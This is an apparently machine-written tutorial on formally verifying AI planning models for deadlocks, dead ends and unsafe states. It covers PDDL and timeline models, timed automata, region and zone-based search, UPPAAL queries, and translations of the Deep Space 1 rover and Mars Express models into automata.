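# Checking AI planning models for deadlocks and unsafe states by formal verification

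## What is a planning model, and when is a state in it unsafe?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions ahead of time. A planner is a program that takes a description of how part of the world behaves, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Engineers use planners in space missions, logistics, and search and rescue. The planner searches using only the description, called the planning model, so a mistake in the model can produce a plan that seems correct but strands or breaks a machine. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or a provably exhaustive search, to determine whether a system or a description of one has a stated property. It can determine whether a planning model permits a state with no way forward, or a state that its designers have declared dangerous.

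### Model, problem, plan and executive

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, list six parts of a typical planning system: the model, the problem, the planner, the plan, an executive and a monitor. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2016), in *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering*, define the model, which they and most of this literature call the "domain model", as a formal specification of whatever does not change from one planning problem to the next, such as the kinds of object, their properties and the actions. The problem specifies an initial state and a goal. The planner returns a plan, the executive carries it out in the world, and the monitor observes the execution. For a rover that has to collect a rock, the model would contain the rules for driving and grasping, the problem would give the positions of the rover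 and the rock, and the executive would send commands to the wheels and the arm.

Shrinah and Eder define a planning problem as a triple (D, s₀, g), where D is the model, s₀ the initial state and g the goal. Applying a plan's n actions in order from s₀ produces the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and the plan solves the problem if g holds in sₙ. These are all states of D, and the definition does not refer to the real world.

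The standard notation for models built from actions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, illustrate it with a vehicle that burns fuel as it drives. In a lightly adapted form, their action looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?v - vehicle ?a ?b - place ?f ?g - level)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?a) (road ?v ?a ?b)
                     (fuel ?v ?f) (one-less ?f ?g))
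  :effect       (and (at ?v ?b) (fuel ?v ?g)
                     (not (at ?v ?a)) (not (fuel ?v ?f))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks, which the planner fills with vehicles, places and fuel levels. The precondition is what must hold before the action: the vehicle is at *a*, it may use a road from *a* to *b*, its tank is at level *f*, and *g* is the next level down. The effect is that the vehicle is now at *b* with its tank at level *g*, and no longer at *a* with its tank at level *f*. Everything else stays the same.

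PDDL's designers follow the maxim "physics, not advice", meaning that a model should describe how things behave, not how to search for a plan. Fox and Long add that any model of a physical system simplifies it. Basic PDDL makes the simplifying assumptions of classical planning, which *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) lists: actions take no time, their outcomes are certain, and the planner knows the full state. PDDL2.1 relaxes the first assumption by giving actions durations.

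A timeline model specifies which values each part of a system may take over time, for how long and in what order. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) describe one for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*. A single variable represents the spacecraft's current activity: pointing at Earth, communicating, undergoing maintenance, making science observations or slewing (turning). A science observation lasts between 36 and 68 minutes, written [36, 68]. Maintenance takes exactly 90 minutes, written [90, 90], and a communication session takes at least 60 minutes, with no upper limit. A science observation can only be followed directly by slewing.

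*Synthesis of timeline-based planning strategies avoiding determinization* (2025) gives the general form. A state variable has a finite set of values, a function T that maps each value to the values that may directly follow it, and a function D that maps each value to its shortest and longest duration. For the orbiter, T(science) = {slewing} and D(science) = (36, 68). Synchronization rules constrain how the variables' values line up in time. For instance, science must fall within the part of the orbit closest to Mars, and communication must fall within a period when a ground station is in view. A solution is a set of timelines, one for each variable, that obeys every rule.

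### States, and how few of them a system can reach

A state is everything the model records about the world at one moment. A transition is a single permitted step from one state to another. A state is reachable if it is the initial state or if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the initial state. In models that include time, waiting is also a transition. *Compositional Detection of Zeno Behaviour in Timed Automata* (Gómez and Bowman, 2006) divides transitions into actions and delays.

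Fox and Long give a problem for their fuel-burning vehicles that is small enough to work through by hand. A truck starts in Rome with half a tank and must get to Paris. A car starts in Paris with a full tank and must get to Rome. A tank can be full, half full or empty, and each drive lowers it by one level. The truck can drive from Rome to Paris, from Rome to Berlin, or from Berlin to Paris; the car can drive from Paris to Berlin, from Berlin to Rome, or from Rome to Madrid.

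With four cities and three fuel levels, each vehicle has 12 conceivable combinations of city and fuel level, so the pair has 144 conceivable states, very few of which can occur. The truck has fuel for one drive, so it is either still in Rome with half a tank, or in Paris or Berlin with an empty one. The car can drive to Berlin and then to Rome, where it arrives with an empty tank, so it cannot reach Madrid. Each vehicle therefore has three reachable combinations, which gives the pair nine reachable states, and the goal holds in exactly one of them.

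### Unsafe states, deadlocks, timelocks and dead ends

An unsafe state is one that the designers have declared must never occur. Some papers call it an "error state" or "critical state". In Shrinah and Eder's microwave oven example, starting the oven before closing the door leads to an error state. Someone has to specify which states are forbidden because the structure of the model doesn't show it. An unsafe state may have many transitions out of it and may even lie on a path to the goal.

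A deadlock is a state from which no action is possible, now or after any permitted delay. The model is in a deadlock when the truck and the car are both out of fuel, since every drive needs fuel. Two of the nine reachable states are deadlocks. One is the goal state, with both vehicles parked where they should be, so a deadlock is not necessarily a fault.

A timelock is a state in which time cannot pass beyond some point and no action is possible before it. *How to stop time stopping* (Bowman and Gomez, 2006) gives the example of a philosopher who will starve unless he picks up a fork within 10 time units, but the fork only becomes free after 15. At time 10, he can neither wait nor pick up the fork. All parts of a model share the same time, so everything else stops too. No physical system can stop time, so a timelock points to an error in the model.

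Terminology varies. Bowman and Gomez call a deadlock an "actionlock" and the philosopher's predicament a "time-actionlock". They also use "timelock" for models that can continue only by performing infinitely many actions in a finite time. Under the narrower definition, which excludes such models, every timelock is a deadlock, but an ordinary deadlock is not a timelock because time still passes.

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal, though actions may still be possible. *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines it the same way but also requires the state itself to be reachable. If the truck drives from Rome to Berlin, it arrives with an empty tank and can't get to Paris, its destination. The car can still drive, so actions remain possible, but none of them lead to the goal. Three of the nine reachable states are dead ends of this kind. Whether a state is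 a dead end depends on the goal. If the truck's destination were Berlin, the same drive would reach it.

A very small mistake can produce a dead end. Suppose the problem description were missing the one line that lets the truck drive from Rome to Paris. The truck could then use its only unit of fuel only to drive to Berlin, and no plan would exist. The initial state would be a dead end, as *The FF Planning System* defines the term.

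### Safety and liveness

To rule out such states, an engineer has to state the requirement as a property of the model's runs, which are sequences of states and the steps between them. Owicki and Lamport (1982) distinguish two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, meaning that the program never enters an unacceptable state. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "The oven never runs with its door open" is a safety property. Cesta and colleagues give a liveness property for the Mars orbiter: whenever the spacecraft performs a science activity, it must later communicate with Earth.

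A finite part of a run is enough to refute a safety property, because it can include the step at which the bad thing happened. A liveness property can't be refuted this way while the run can still continue, because the transmission might still come. The counterexample must be a run that either goes on forever without the transmission or gets stuck before it. Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, show how to split a property specified as an automaton into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original.

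"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A rover that never moves satisfies every safety property about collisions, even though it never collects a rock. Freedom from deadlock is a safety property. Freedom from dead ends fits this classification less well because it requires that the goal remain possible from every reachable state, and a single run shows only what happened.

### Validating a plan, testing a planner, checking a model

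The easiest check is to validate a single finished plan. A plan validator is a fairly small program that runs the plan's steps on the model and confirms that each action's conditions hold when it is executed and that the goal holds at the end. The result applies only to that plan. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, observe that a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate, because anyone can check it by running it.

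Testing extends this to a sample. Engineers have the planner produce many plans and check each against the required properties. Cesta and colleagues note that testing can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. The problem with the truck and the car, for example, has three plans, which differ only in when the truck makes its one drive. All three are fine, so a tester could check every one and never see the truck stranded in Berlin.

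Model checking is an automatic search of all reachable states of a model to decide whether a stated property holds. For a simple safety property, the checker starts from the initial state and follows every transition out of every state it finds, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is a run ending in the violation that engineers can replay to find the faulty rule. If it runs out of new states, the property holds in every reachable state of the model. For a model with nine states, the same search can be done by hand.

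Each additional vehicle with three possible conditions triples the number of states, so ten vehicles have 59,049 states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. This growth, usually called state explosion, makes the states hard to search. Models with continuous time have infinitely many states, and searching them relies on timed automata, which are finite diagrams with clocks.

A planner and a model checker both search the same graph of states, but the planner looks for a path to the goal and the checker looks for a path to something bad. Finding no path is a disappointment for the planner's user, but for the checker's user it proves that nothing bad can be reached, provided that the search was complete. This result is also much harder to double-check than a plan. Wang and Abdulaziz note that evidence that no plan exists can, in the worst case, be exponentially long in the size of the problem.

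### Verification and validation

The checks described so far compare a model with a written property. Engineers call this verification, which means checking whether a system or model meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking whether the model and the requirements fit the real task. Cesta and colleagues use the common slogans "building the system right" for verification and "building the right system" for validation. They classify the model checking of planning models as "domain validation", which is confusing because checking a formal model against a formal property is verification by their own definitions.

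McCluskey and colleagues make a related distinction between consistent and accurate models. A model is consistent if some interpretation makes all its assertions true. A model with an action that adds both a fact and its negation is inconsistent, and a program can detect this without knowing what the model is about. A model is accurate if its assertions are true under the interpretation that maps its terms to the things in the requirements. Where the requirements exist only in prose or in experts' heads, checking accuracy remains informal.

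If the real road from Rome to Paris is closed, the nine-state model is still consistent and all three plans still pass the validator, but the truck can't complete any of them. More generally, Cesta and colleagues explain that when a model misrepresents the environment, a planner can return plans that are correct according to the model but useless in practice.

For any planning model, we can ask whether it is possible to show that no permitted sequence of actions and delays leads to a bad state. If it is, we also need to ask what that result establishes about the actual rover, which drives on ground the model only approximates.

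## How does a timed-automata model checker examine every reachable state?

The truck and the car together had nine reachable states, few enough to search by hand. Once a model includes time, the truck may be 1 minute into its drive, or 1.37 minutes, or any of infinitely many values in between, so a program that lists states one at a time will never finish. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) introduced a model that measures continuous time but restricts how those measurements can be used, so that a program can still search everything the model can do.

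### Locations, clocks, guards and invariants

A timed automaton is a finite diagram of locations and edges, with clocks that all start at zero and rise at the same rate. Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, in *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, define it as a tuple (L, ℓ₀, C, Σ, I, E). L is a finite set of locations, ℓ₀ the initial location, C a finite set of clocks and Σ a finite set of action names. I gives each location an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there. E is a set of edges (ℓ, g, a, r, ℓ′), each leading from ℓ to ℓ′ and carrying the action name a. The guard g must hold when the edge is taken, and the clocks in the set r are then reset to zero. Guards and invariants are built from comparisons between a clock and a whole number, such as x ≥ 5, joined by "and".

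A water pump that rests for exactly 10 minutes and then runs for between 5 and 20 needs two locations and one clock:

```
location off     invariant x <= 10
location on      invariant x <= 20
edge off -> on   action start   guard x >= 10   reset x
edge on -> off   action stop    guard x >= 5    reset x
```

The guard on *start* keeps the pump from starting before minute 10, and the invariant of *off* keeps it from staying off any longer, so it starts at exactly minute 10. Without that invariant, the pump could stay off forever, because a guard permits a transition but cannot force one, as Bengtsson and Yi explain in *Timed Automata*. Alur and Dill's original automata had no invariants and instead enforced progress by counting only infinite runs that visit certain locations infinitely often. Invariants came later, and the main tools adopted them because they were simpler.

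A state of the automaton is a pair (ℓ, v), where ℓ is the current location and v gives the value of every clock. There are two kinds of step:

- **Delay:** (ℓ, v) becomes (ℓ, v + d). Every clock rises by d, and the invariant of ℓ must hold the whole time.
- **Action:** (ℓ, v) becomes (ℓ′, v′) along an edge whose guard holds for v. The clocks in r drop to zero, the others keep their values, and the invariant of ℓ′ must hold for v′.

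In one run, the pump waits 10 minutes in *off*, starts, waits 7.3 minutes in *on*, and stops. The wait in *on* could be any number of minutes from 5 to 20, and each value gives a different run, so there are infinitely many runs.

Engineers usually model a system as a network of small automata that synchronise over channels. If a controller has an edge labelled `start!` and the pump has one labelled `start?`, the two automata can take those edges only at the same instant. Time advances at the same rate in every automaton. A network is shorthand for one large automaton, the product, whose locations are combinations of the components' locations. The invariants of all the components' current locations apply at once, and a synchronised step needs the guards on both edges to hold.

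The chapter by Bouyer and colleagues gives an example of two processes that share one resource. Each process is idle, trying to get the resource or working with it, and the resource is available or in use. Only 8 of the 18 possible combinations are reachable, and none of those 8 has both processes working at once. Building the full product of the automata takes a lot of computation, so the model checker UPPAAL builds only the parts its search reaches. UPPAAL also lets the automata share bounded integers and arrays, which makes it practical to translate planning models into such networks.

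### Regions: finitely many groups of clock values

A checker that advances time in fixed ticks can miss behaviour, however small the ticks are. Alur and Dill give an automaton in which an event *a* happens at every whole time unit and an event *b* follows it after a gap that shrinks each time, such as 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. This can go on forever in continuous time, but with any fixed tick the gap eventually has to be shorter than the tick, and the run cannot continue.

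Their solution was to group clock values that the automaton has no means of telling apart. For each clock x, let cₓ be the largest constant that the model compares it with. Two assignments of values to the clocks, v and v′, are region-equivalent if three conditions hold:

1. For every clock x, v(x) and v′(x) have the same whole-number part, or both are greater than cₓ.
2. For every clock x that is not above cₓ, the fractional part is zero in both assignments or in neither.
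3. For every two clocks that are not above their constants, the fractional parts come in the same order in both assignments.

Conditions 1 and 2 determine which guards hold now, since guards contain only whole-number constants. Condition 3 determines which clock will reach its next whole number first, and so which guards will change next. The exact value of x above cₓ is irrelevant because nothing in the model compares x with a larger number. If a model uses fractions, multiplying every constant by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers without changing which runs are possible.

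For the pump, x = 7.3 and x = 7.8 are in the same region. At either value, the pump in *on* can stop immediately or wait and stop later, and only the maximum wait differs. In general, an automaton can take the same actions from two equivalent states, perhaps after different delays, and arrive at states that are again equivalent. A checker can therefore replace the infinitely many clock values with regions and search the resulting finite graph, called the region automaton. The region automaton can reach a location exactly when the original automaton can.

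How large is that graph? For n clocks, Alur and Dill bound the number of regions by

n! · 2ⁿ · ∏(2cₓ + 2),

where the product runs over the clocks. The factor 2c + 2 is the exact count for a single clock: c + 1 whole values from 0 to c, c gaps between them, and one region for everything above c. The rest of the formula allows for the possible orders of the fractional parts, including ties.

The pump's largest constant is 20, so its clock has 42 regions: 21 whole values, 20 gaps and the region above 20. The general formula gives an upper bound of 84. For two clocks with constants of 20, the bound is 2 · 4 · 42² = 14,112 regions. A direct count gives 2,564, which is well below the bound but still far more than the 42 for one clock. For ten such clocks the bound is about 6 × 10²⁵, and the checker has to combine the regions with every location of the network.

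The number of regions also depends on the unit of time. Writing the pump's timings in seconds makes its largest constant 1,200 and gives 2,402 regions, even though the pump's behavior is unchanged.

### Decidable, but PSPACE-complete

Because the region automaton is finite, reachability is decidable. This means an algorithm can take any timed automaton and any location and always finish with a correct answer about whether some run reaches that location. Alur and Dill proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, so the check can be slow for large automata.

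In principle, a program needs little memory because it can explore one path through the region automaton at a time and store only its current position. To prove that the problem is hard, Alur and Dill take a computer whose memory is a tape of n cells and encode its computation in an automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, so that deciding what the automaton can do means deciding whether the computer halts. The encoding still works if time advances in whole steps, so a modeller can't avoid the worst case by giving up continuous time.

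Srivathsan (2022) remarks in *Reachability in timed automata* that there is no theoretical hope of an efficient algorithm, but that three decades of work have produced industrial-strength tools. These tools perform well because they don't use regions.

### Zones and difference bound matrices

A zone is a set of clock values described by bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 20 and y − x = 10. One zone can cover many regions. The pump needs only two zones, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 in *off* and 0 ≤ x ≤ 20 in *on*. The region automaton needs 62 states for the same values, 21 in *off* and 41 in *on*. For a small lamp with one clock, Bengtsson and Yi count 8 zone states and more than 50 region states. Converting minutes to seconds changes the numbers in each zone but not the number of zones.

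Checkers store a zone as a difference bound matrix. Add an imaginary clock 0 that always reads zero, and every bound takes the form "row clock minus column clock is at most m". Suppose the pump has a second clock y, which no edge resets, so that it shows the time since the pump was installed. During the pump's first spell in *on*, y is always exactly 10 minutes ahead of x, and the matrix is:

| row − column ≤ | 0 | x | y |
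|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **x** | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| **y** | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The −10 in the top row means 0 − y ≤ −10, or y ≥ 10. The 30 in the bottom row means y ≤ 30, which follows from two other entries, y − x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 20. Deriving all such consequences is a shortest-path problem on a graph whose nodes are the clocks, and it takes time proportional to n³ for n clocks. Once the matrix is in this tightened form, the other operations are faster. According to Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-based verification of timed automata*, resetting a clock or letting time pass takes time proportional to n, and testing whether one zone contains another takes time proportional to n².

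The checker detects contradictory clock bounds by adding them. To test whether the pump can be in this zone with y < 10, it adds y − 0 < 10 to the zone's bound 0 − y ≤ −10. The result is 0 < 0, which is false, so no clock values satisfy both bounds.

### The forward search, step by step

The checker keeps a list of pairs of a location and a zone that it still has to explore, and a store of the pairs it has found. It starts in the initial location with all clocks at zero and lets time pass as far as the invariant allows. Then it takes pairs off the list, and for each edge out of the location it performs the following steps:

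1. **Guard.** Intersect the zone with the guard. If nothing is left, no state in the zone can take this edge.
2. **Reset.** Set the clocks that the edge resets to zero.
3. **Delay.** Remove the upper bounds on the clocks, so that the zone includes every value reachable by waiting, then intersect it with the new location's invariant.
4. **Extrapolate.** Loosen any bound that involves constants larger than the model can notice.
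5. **Compare.** If the store already has a zone for this location that contains the new one, discard the new one. Otherwise store it and add it to the list.

The search ends when it reaches a zone that contains a bad state or when the list is empty. If it reaches such a zone, the edges that led there give the counterexample.

Without step 4, the search might run forever. Each time the pump starts, y is further ahead of x. The lead is 10 minutes at the first start, between 25 and 40 at the second, between 40 and 70 at the third, and so on. No zone contains the next one, so step 5 would never discard anything.

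Suppose we want to know whether the pump can ever run during its first 10 minutes. The question compares y with 10, and nothing in the model compares it with anything larger. Extrapolation replaces the new zone by the smallest zone that contains it and uses only constants within these limits. In the matrix, the checker deletes an upper bound that exceeds the largest constant for its row clock, and weakens a lower bound that lies beyond the largest constant for its column clock. The whole search then takes five rows:

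| Location | Clock values after waiting | After extrapolation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | y = x, x ≤ 10 | unchanged | stored |
| on | y − x = 10, x ≤ 20 | unchanged | stored |
| off | 15 ≤ y − x ≤ 30, x ≤ 10 | y − x > 10, x ≤ 10 | stored |
| on | y − x > 20, x ≤ 20 | y − x > 10, x ≤ 20 | stored |
| off | y − x > 15, x ≤ 10 | y − x > 10, x ≤ 10 | already in the store |

Four zones cover every state the pump can reach. In both *on* zones y is at least 10, so the pump never runs in its first 10 minutes.

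The third row includes clock values that cannot occur, such as x = 0 and y = 12 in *off*, even though the pump cannot stop before minute 15. These extra values do not affect the answer, because y only increases and every condition in the model and the question gives the same result for y = 12 as for y = 15. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* states the general theorem that the search always ends and finds exactly the reachable locations, as long as every guard compares a single clock with a constant and extrapolation respects the largest constants.

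The theorem fails for guards that compare the difference between two clocks with a constant, such as x − y < 2. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* gives an automaton with four clocks for which every extrapolation into a finite set of zones produces a wrong reachability result. The extrapolation loses the relation between two clock differences that prevents one edge from being taken, so the search reports a location as reachable when no run reaches it. Extrapolation only adds clock values, so it can cause false alarms but cannot make the search miss a reachable state.

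Modellers can remove such guards by rewriting the model, but this sometimes requires exponentially more locations. TChecker, an open-source checker, uses a newer method that leaves zones unchanged and discards a new zone if everything that could follow from it could also follow from a stored zone. For ordinary guards, this test is as fast as testing containment. With difference guards it is NP-complete, although shortcuts have kept it fast in experiments.

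In either method, most of the computation goes into comparing each new zone with all the stored zones for its location. A network with many clocks running independently can still produce an exponential number of zones.

### Asking questions in UPPAAL

UPPAAL's current release is 5.0.0, which UPPAAL's *Changelog* dates to 21 June 2023. The download page, UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses*, also offers a development snapshot, 5.1.0-beta6. The user writes the network of automata and then a list of queries. In these, A stands for all runs from the initial state and E for at least one, while [] stands for every state of a run and <> for some state of it. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines five combinations:

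| Query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `E<> p` | Some run reaches a state where p holds. |
| `A[] p` | p holds in every state of every run. |
| `E[] p` | Some run has p holding in all its states. |
| `A<> p` | Every run reaches a state where p holds. |
| `p --> q` | Whenever p holds, q holds then or later, on every run. |

The question about the pump is written `E<> Pump.on and y < 10`, and the answer is no. An engineer would more often write it as a requirement, `A[] Pump.on imply y >= 10`, and the answer to that is yes. Both queries require the same search, because a property p holds in every reachable state exactly when no run reaches a state where p fails. The checker can answer yes to an `E<>` query as soon as it finds one state that satisfies the condition, but it must search the entire reachable state space before it can answer no.

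The last two queries in the table express liveness. For the Mars orbiter, the rule that science must lead to communication would be written `Orbiter.science --> Orbiter.communicate`. Only a whole run can refute such a rule, so a list of reachable states is not enough to check it.

In UPPAAL, `deadlock` is a built-in condition that is true in every deadlocked state and can be used only in queries. The query `A[] not deadlock`, an example in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries*, therefore holds if every reachable state allows some action, either immediately or after a delay. The pump passes this check, but it would fail if its *stop* edge mistakenly had the guard x ≥ 25, because the pump would reach minute 20 in *on* and be unable to stop or wait.

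### Which additions lose decidability

Tools can translate some extensions back into ordinary timed automata. The chapter by Bouyer and colleagues lists edges that set a clock to a whole number other than zero or copy one clock to another, and urgent locations, which the automaton must leave without any time passing. A model can also track a running total, such as energy used, as long as no guard depends on it, and a checker can even compute the smallest total needed to reach a location.

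Other additions that look just as modest make reachability undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer correctly for every model, although particular models may still be easy to check.

No algorithm can decide reachability for every model with two unbounded counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Such counters can simulate any computer program, so the algorithm would also have to decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. Clocks can act as these counters if edges may add 1 to them and subtract 1 from them, even when no time passes. Integer variables cause the same problem unless they are bounded, so Wang and Abdulaziz give every variable in their networks a finite range. They point out that unbounded numbers make planning itself undecidable.

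A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and later resume from the same value. It would be the natural way to record a machine's total working time, excluding breaks. Allowing clocks to pause gives timed automata the full expressive power of hybrid automata, in which quantities may change at varying rates. Checkers can still analyse a stopwatch model through an over-approximation, which allows everything the model does and possibly more. If a state is unreachable in the over-approximation, it is also unreachable in the model, but a state reported as reachable may be a false alarm.

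Modelling a battery that drains faster uphill, or a tank that empties more slowly as its level falls, requires a hybrid automaton, and reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general. PDDL can describe such continuous processes, so timed automata cannot represent some planning models exactly.

Most extensions that allow guards such as x + y ≤ 5 make model checking undecidable. If constants are replaced by unknowns, the question of whether any values would make a property hold is also undecidable, except in special cases, such as when there is only one clock.

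Alur and Dill proved that it is also undecidable whether a second timed automaton, written as the requirement, permits everything the first one does. This limits how engineers can state requirements. The problem becomes decidable, again in PSPACE, if the second automaton is deterministic, meaning that each timed sequence of actions can take it along only one path.

UPPAAL also has a statistical mode, which accepts clocks with arbitrary rates of change and guards with arbitrary arithmetic. It simulates many random runs and estimates how often a property holds, so as with any test, the results cover only the runs it sampled.

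## How is a planner's model translated into timed automata?

UPPAAL cannot read PDDL or a timeline model, so the planning model must first be translated into a network of timed automata, usually by a program. Timeline models are easier to translate because a state variable, with its values, permitted successors and durations, is already close to an automaton with one clock.

### The rover and the rock

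In May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft as an experiment. Its planner, the Heuristic Scheduling Testbed System (HSTS), reads timeline models written in its own Domain Description Language (DDL). In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund give an algorithm that translates part of DDL into UPPAAL's automata, and illustrate it with a rover that collects a rock.

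The model has two state variables. The rover is at the spacecraft (atS), driving to the rock (gotoRock), picking it up (getRock) or driving back (gotoS). The rock is either at its original location (atL) or with the rover (withRover). Each value has the following constraints:

| Value | Duration | Directly after | Directly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover.atS | 0 to 10 | gotoS | gotoRock |
| Rover.gotoRock | 5 to 20 | atS or getRock | getRock |
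| Rover.getRock | 3 to 9 | gotoRock | gotoS or gotoRock |
| Rover.gotoS | no limits | getRock | atS |
| Rock.atL | no limits | | withRover |
| Rock.withRover | no limits | atL | |

The rover may go from getRock straight to gotoRock to fetch another rock. Another constraint links the two timelines by requiring Rock.withRover to begin exactly when Rover.getRock ends.

The algorithm creates one automaton with its own clock for each state variable, and one location for each value. The permitted successors become edges, and every edge resets the clock, so the clock always shows how long the current value has lasted. A maximum duration becomes an invariant of the location, and a minimum duration becomes a guard on the edges out of it. The link between the timelines becomes a channel, here called `ch1`:

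```
Rover, clock c1
location atS        invariant c1 <= 10
location gotoRock   invariant c1 <= 20
location getRock    invariant c1 <= 9
location gotoS
edge atS -> gotoRock                             reset c1
edge gotoRock -> getRock   guard c1 >= 5         reset c1
edge getRock -> gotoS      guard c1 >= 3  ch1?   reset c1
edge getRock -> gotoRock   guard c1 >= 3  ch1?   reset c1
edge gotoS -> atS                                reset c1

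Rock, clock c2
location atL
location withRover
edge atL -> withRover                     ch1!   reset c2
```

The rover can leave getRock only when the rock's automaton takes its edge at the same instant, which is what the link requires.

A planner's goal corresponds to a reachability query. HSTS would look for a plan that ends with the rock on board, and the matching query is `E<> Rock.withRover`. To see why it holds, add a clock t for the total time elapsed. Starting with the rover at the spacecraft and the rock in place, the forward search produces these zones:

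| Rover | Rock | Clock values after waiting | t on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| atS | atL | t = c1, c1 ≤ 10 | 0 |
| gotoRock | atL | 0 ≤ t − c1 ≤ 10, c1 ≤ 20 | 0 to 10 |
| getRock | atL | 5 ≤ t − c1 ≤ 30, c1 ≤ 9 | 5 to 30 |
| gotoS | withRover | 8 ≤ t − c1 ≤ 39 | 8 to 39 |

Every zone contains some clock values that satisfy the next guard, so the search reaches withRover and the answer is yes. The rover collects the rock after at least 0 + 5 + 3 = 8 time units and at most 10 + 20 + 9 = 39. HSTS's plan for this goal has the same ranges. The query returns only "yes" and a run, but an engineer can use the extra clock, `t`, to check the limits. `E<> Rock.withRover and t < 8` fails, and `A[] t > 39 imply Rock.withRover` holds.

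Khatib and colleagues suggest several uses for such queries. If the checker can reach a state that combines two values that should exclude each other, the model is probably missing a constraint. If it cannot reach some value, the constraints probably contradict each other. UPPAAL can also help check the planner. If it finds a run that reaches the goal when the planner finds no plan, that is evidence of a fault in the planner. Even this tiny model has a flaw, because nothing returns the rock to atL, so a second trip to fetch it ends in a deadlock.

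The algorithm works well only for models of limited size and complexity. Khatib and colleagues see a need for simplified "abstract" versions of complete HSTS models, which adds another translation step. Some DDL constraints are also harder to express than "begins when the other ends". For example, `before[3,5]` requires a gap of 3 to 5 time units between two intervals, so the automata need a clock to measure it. If a rule requires a response exactly 5 time units after every occurrence of some value, any number of responses may be pending at once, and an automaton's fixed number of clocks may not be enough to time them all.

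No translation can remove this difficulty entirely. *Model checking* (2019) proves that timeline-based planning over continuous time is undecidable in general, but decidable when the rules are restricted, for instance to simple ones that refer only to later intervals. Translators therefore have to accept a limited constraint language.

### Observer automata

Cesta and colleagues translate the Mars Express model in much the same way, with an automaton and a clock for each state variable. They treat the constraints between timelines differently. The channel in the rover model makes it impossible to break the constraint. In the Mars Express translation, a separate automaton, the observer, records when a run has broken one. It has two locations, DT_OK and DT_KO, where DT stands for "domain theory":

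```
edge DT_OK -> DT_KO   guard Comm and not Available
edge DT_OK -> DT_KO   guard Maintenance and not Apocentre
edge DT_OK -> DT_KO   guard Science and not Pericentre
edge DT_KO -> DT_KO
```

The guards compare the spacecraft's current activity with the current values of the ground-station and orbit timelines. The orbit's pericentre is the part closest to Mars, and its apocentre is the part farthest away. A shared channel called `pulse` synchronises the observer's edges with the value changes in the other automata. No edge leads back to DT_OK, so the observer's current location shows whether the run has ever broken a constraint. A reachability search can therefore find violations by checking individual states instead of whole runs.

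Queries have to include the observer because the spacecraft's automaton can enter Science anywhere in the orbit, so many of the network's runs don't correspond to a valid plan. The query `E<> bad and Observer.DT_OK` checks whether a valid run can reach a bad state. Without the second condition, the checker may return a counterexample in which the spacecraft had already broken the mission's rules.

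The same method can check a finished plan. For each planned timeline, Cesta and colleagues add an automaton that changes value at the times the plan specifies. They also add edges that take the observer to its failure location if the actual value differs from the planned one. The plan is valid if the observer never reaches that location. If the plan allows a range of times for a step, the translation can use that range instead of an exact time, and the checker then examines every way of executing the plan.

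The observer's guards also show how easily a translation can weaken a rule. Each guard tests whether one activity falls outside a permitted period. This test is right for science, which must take place within the pericentre period. But the model requires maintenance to start and end exactly when the apocentre period does. Maintenance lasts 90 minutes, so the guard matches this rule only if the apocentre period also lasts exactly 90 minutes. If the period were longer, the guard would miss maintenance that started late within it.

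### Actions with durations

In PDDL, an action with a duration, or durative action, changes the state at its start and at its end, and it can have conditions that must hold all the way through. Wang and Abdulaziz use a planning benchmark in which someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. The person has only one free hand and so can mend only one fuse at a time. In simplified form, the actions are:

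```
(:durative-action light-match
  :parameters (?m - match)
  :duration   (= ?duration 5)
  :condition  (at start (unused ?m))
  :effect     (and (at start (not (unused ?m)))
                   (at start (light ?m))
                   (at end (not (light ?m)))))

(:durative-action mend-fuse
  :parameters (?f - fuse ?m - match)
  :duration   (= ?duration (mend-time ?f))
  :condition  (and (at start (handfree))
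                   (over all (light ?m)))
  :effect     (and (at start (not (handfree)))
                   (at end (mended ?f))
                   (at end (handfree))))
```

The condition marked "over all" requires the match to stay lit throughout the repair. With one match that burns for 5 seconds and three fuses that take 2 seconds each, no plan exists, because the three repairs need more than 5 seconds of light. With one match and a single fuse that takes 5 seconds, the only plan that works is to light the match and begin the repair at the same instant.

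In *Temporal Planning as Refinement-Based Model Checking*, Heinz, Wehrle and colleagues turn each action into an automaton with four locations: off, starting, running and finishing. An action here is a template applied to specific objects, so mending fuse 1 and mending fuse 2 have separate automata. A clock measures how long the action has been running, and an integer variable with the value 0 or 1 represents each fact, such as whether the match is lit.

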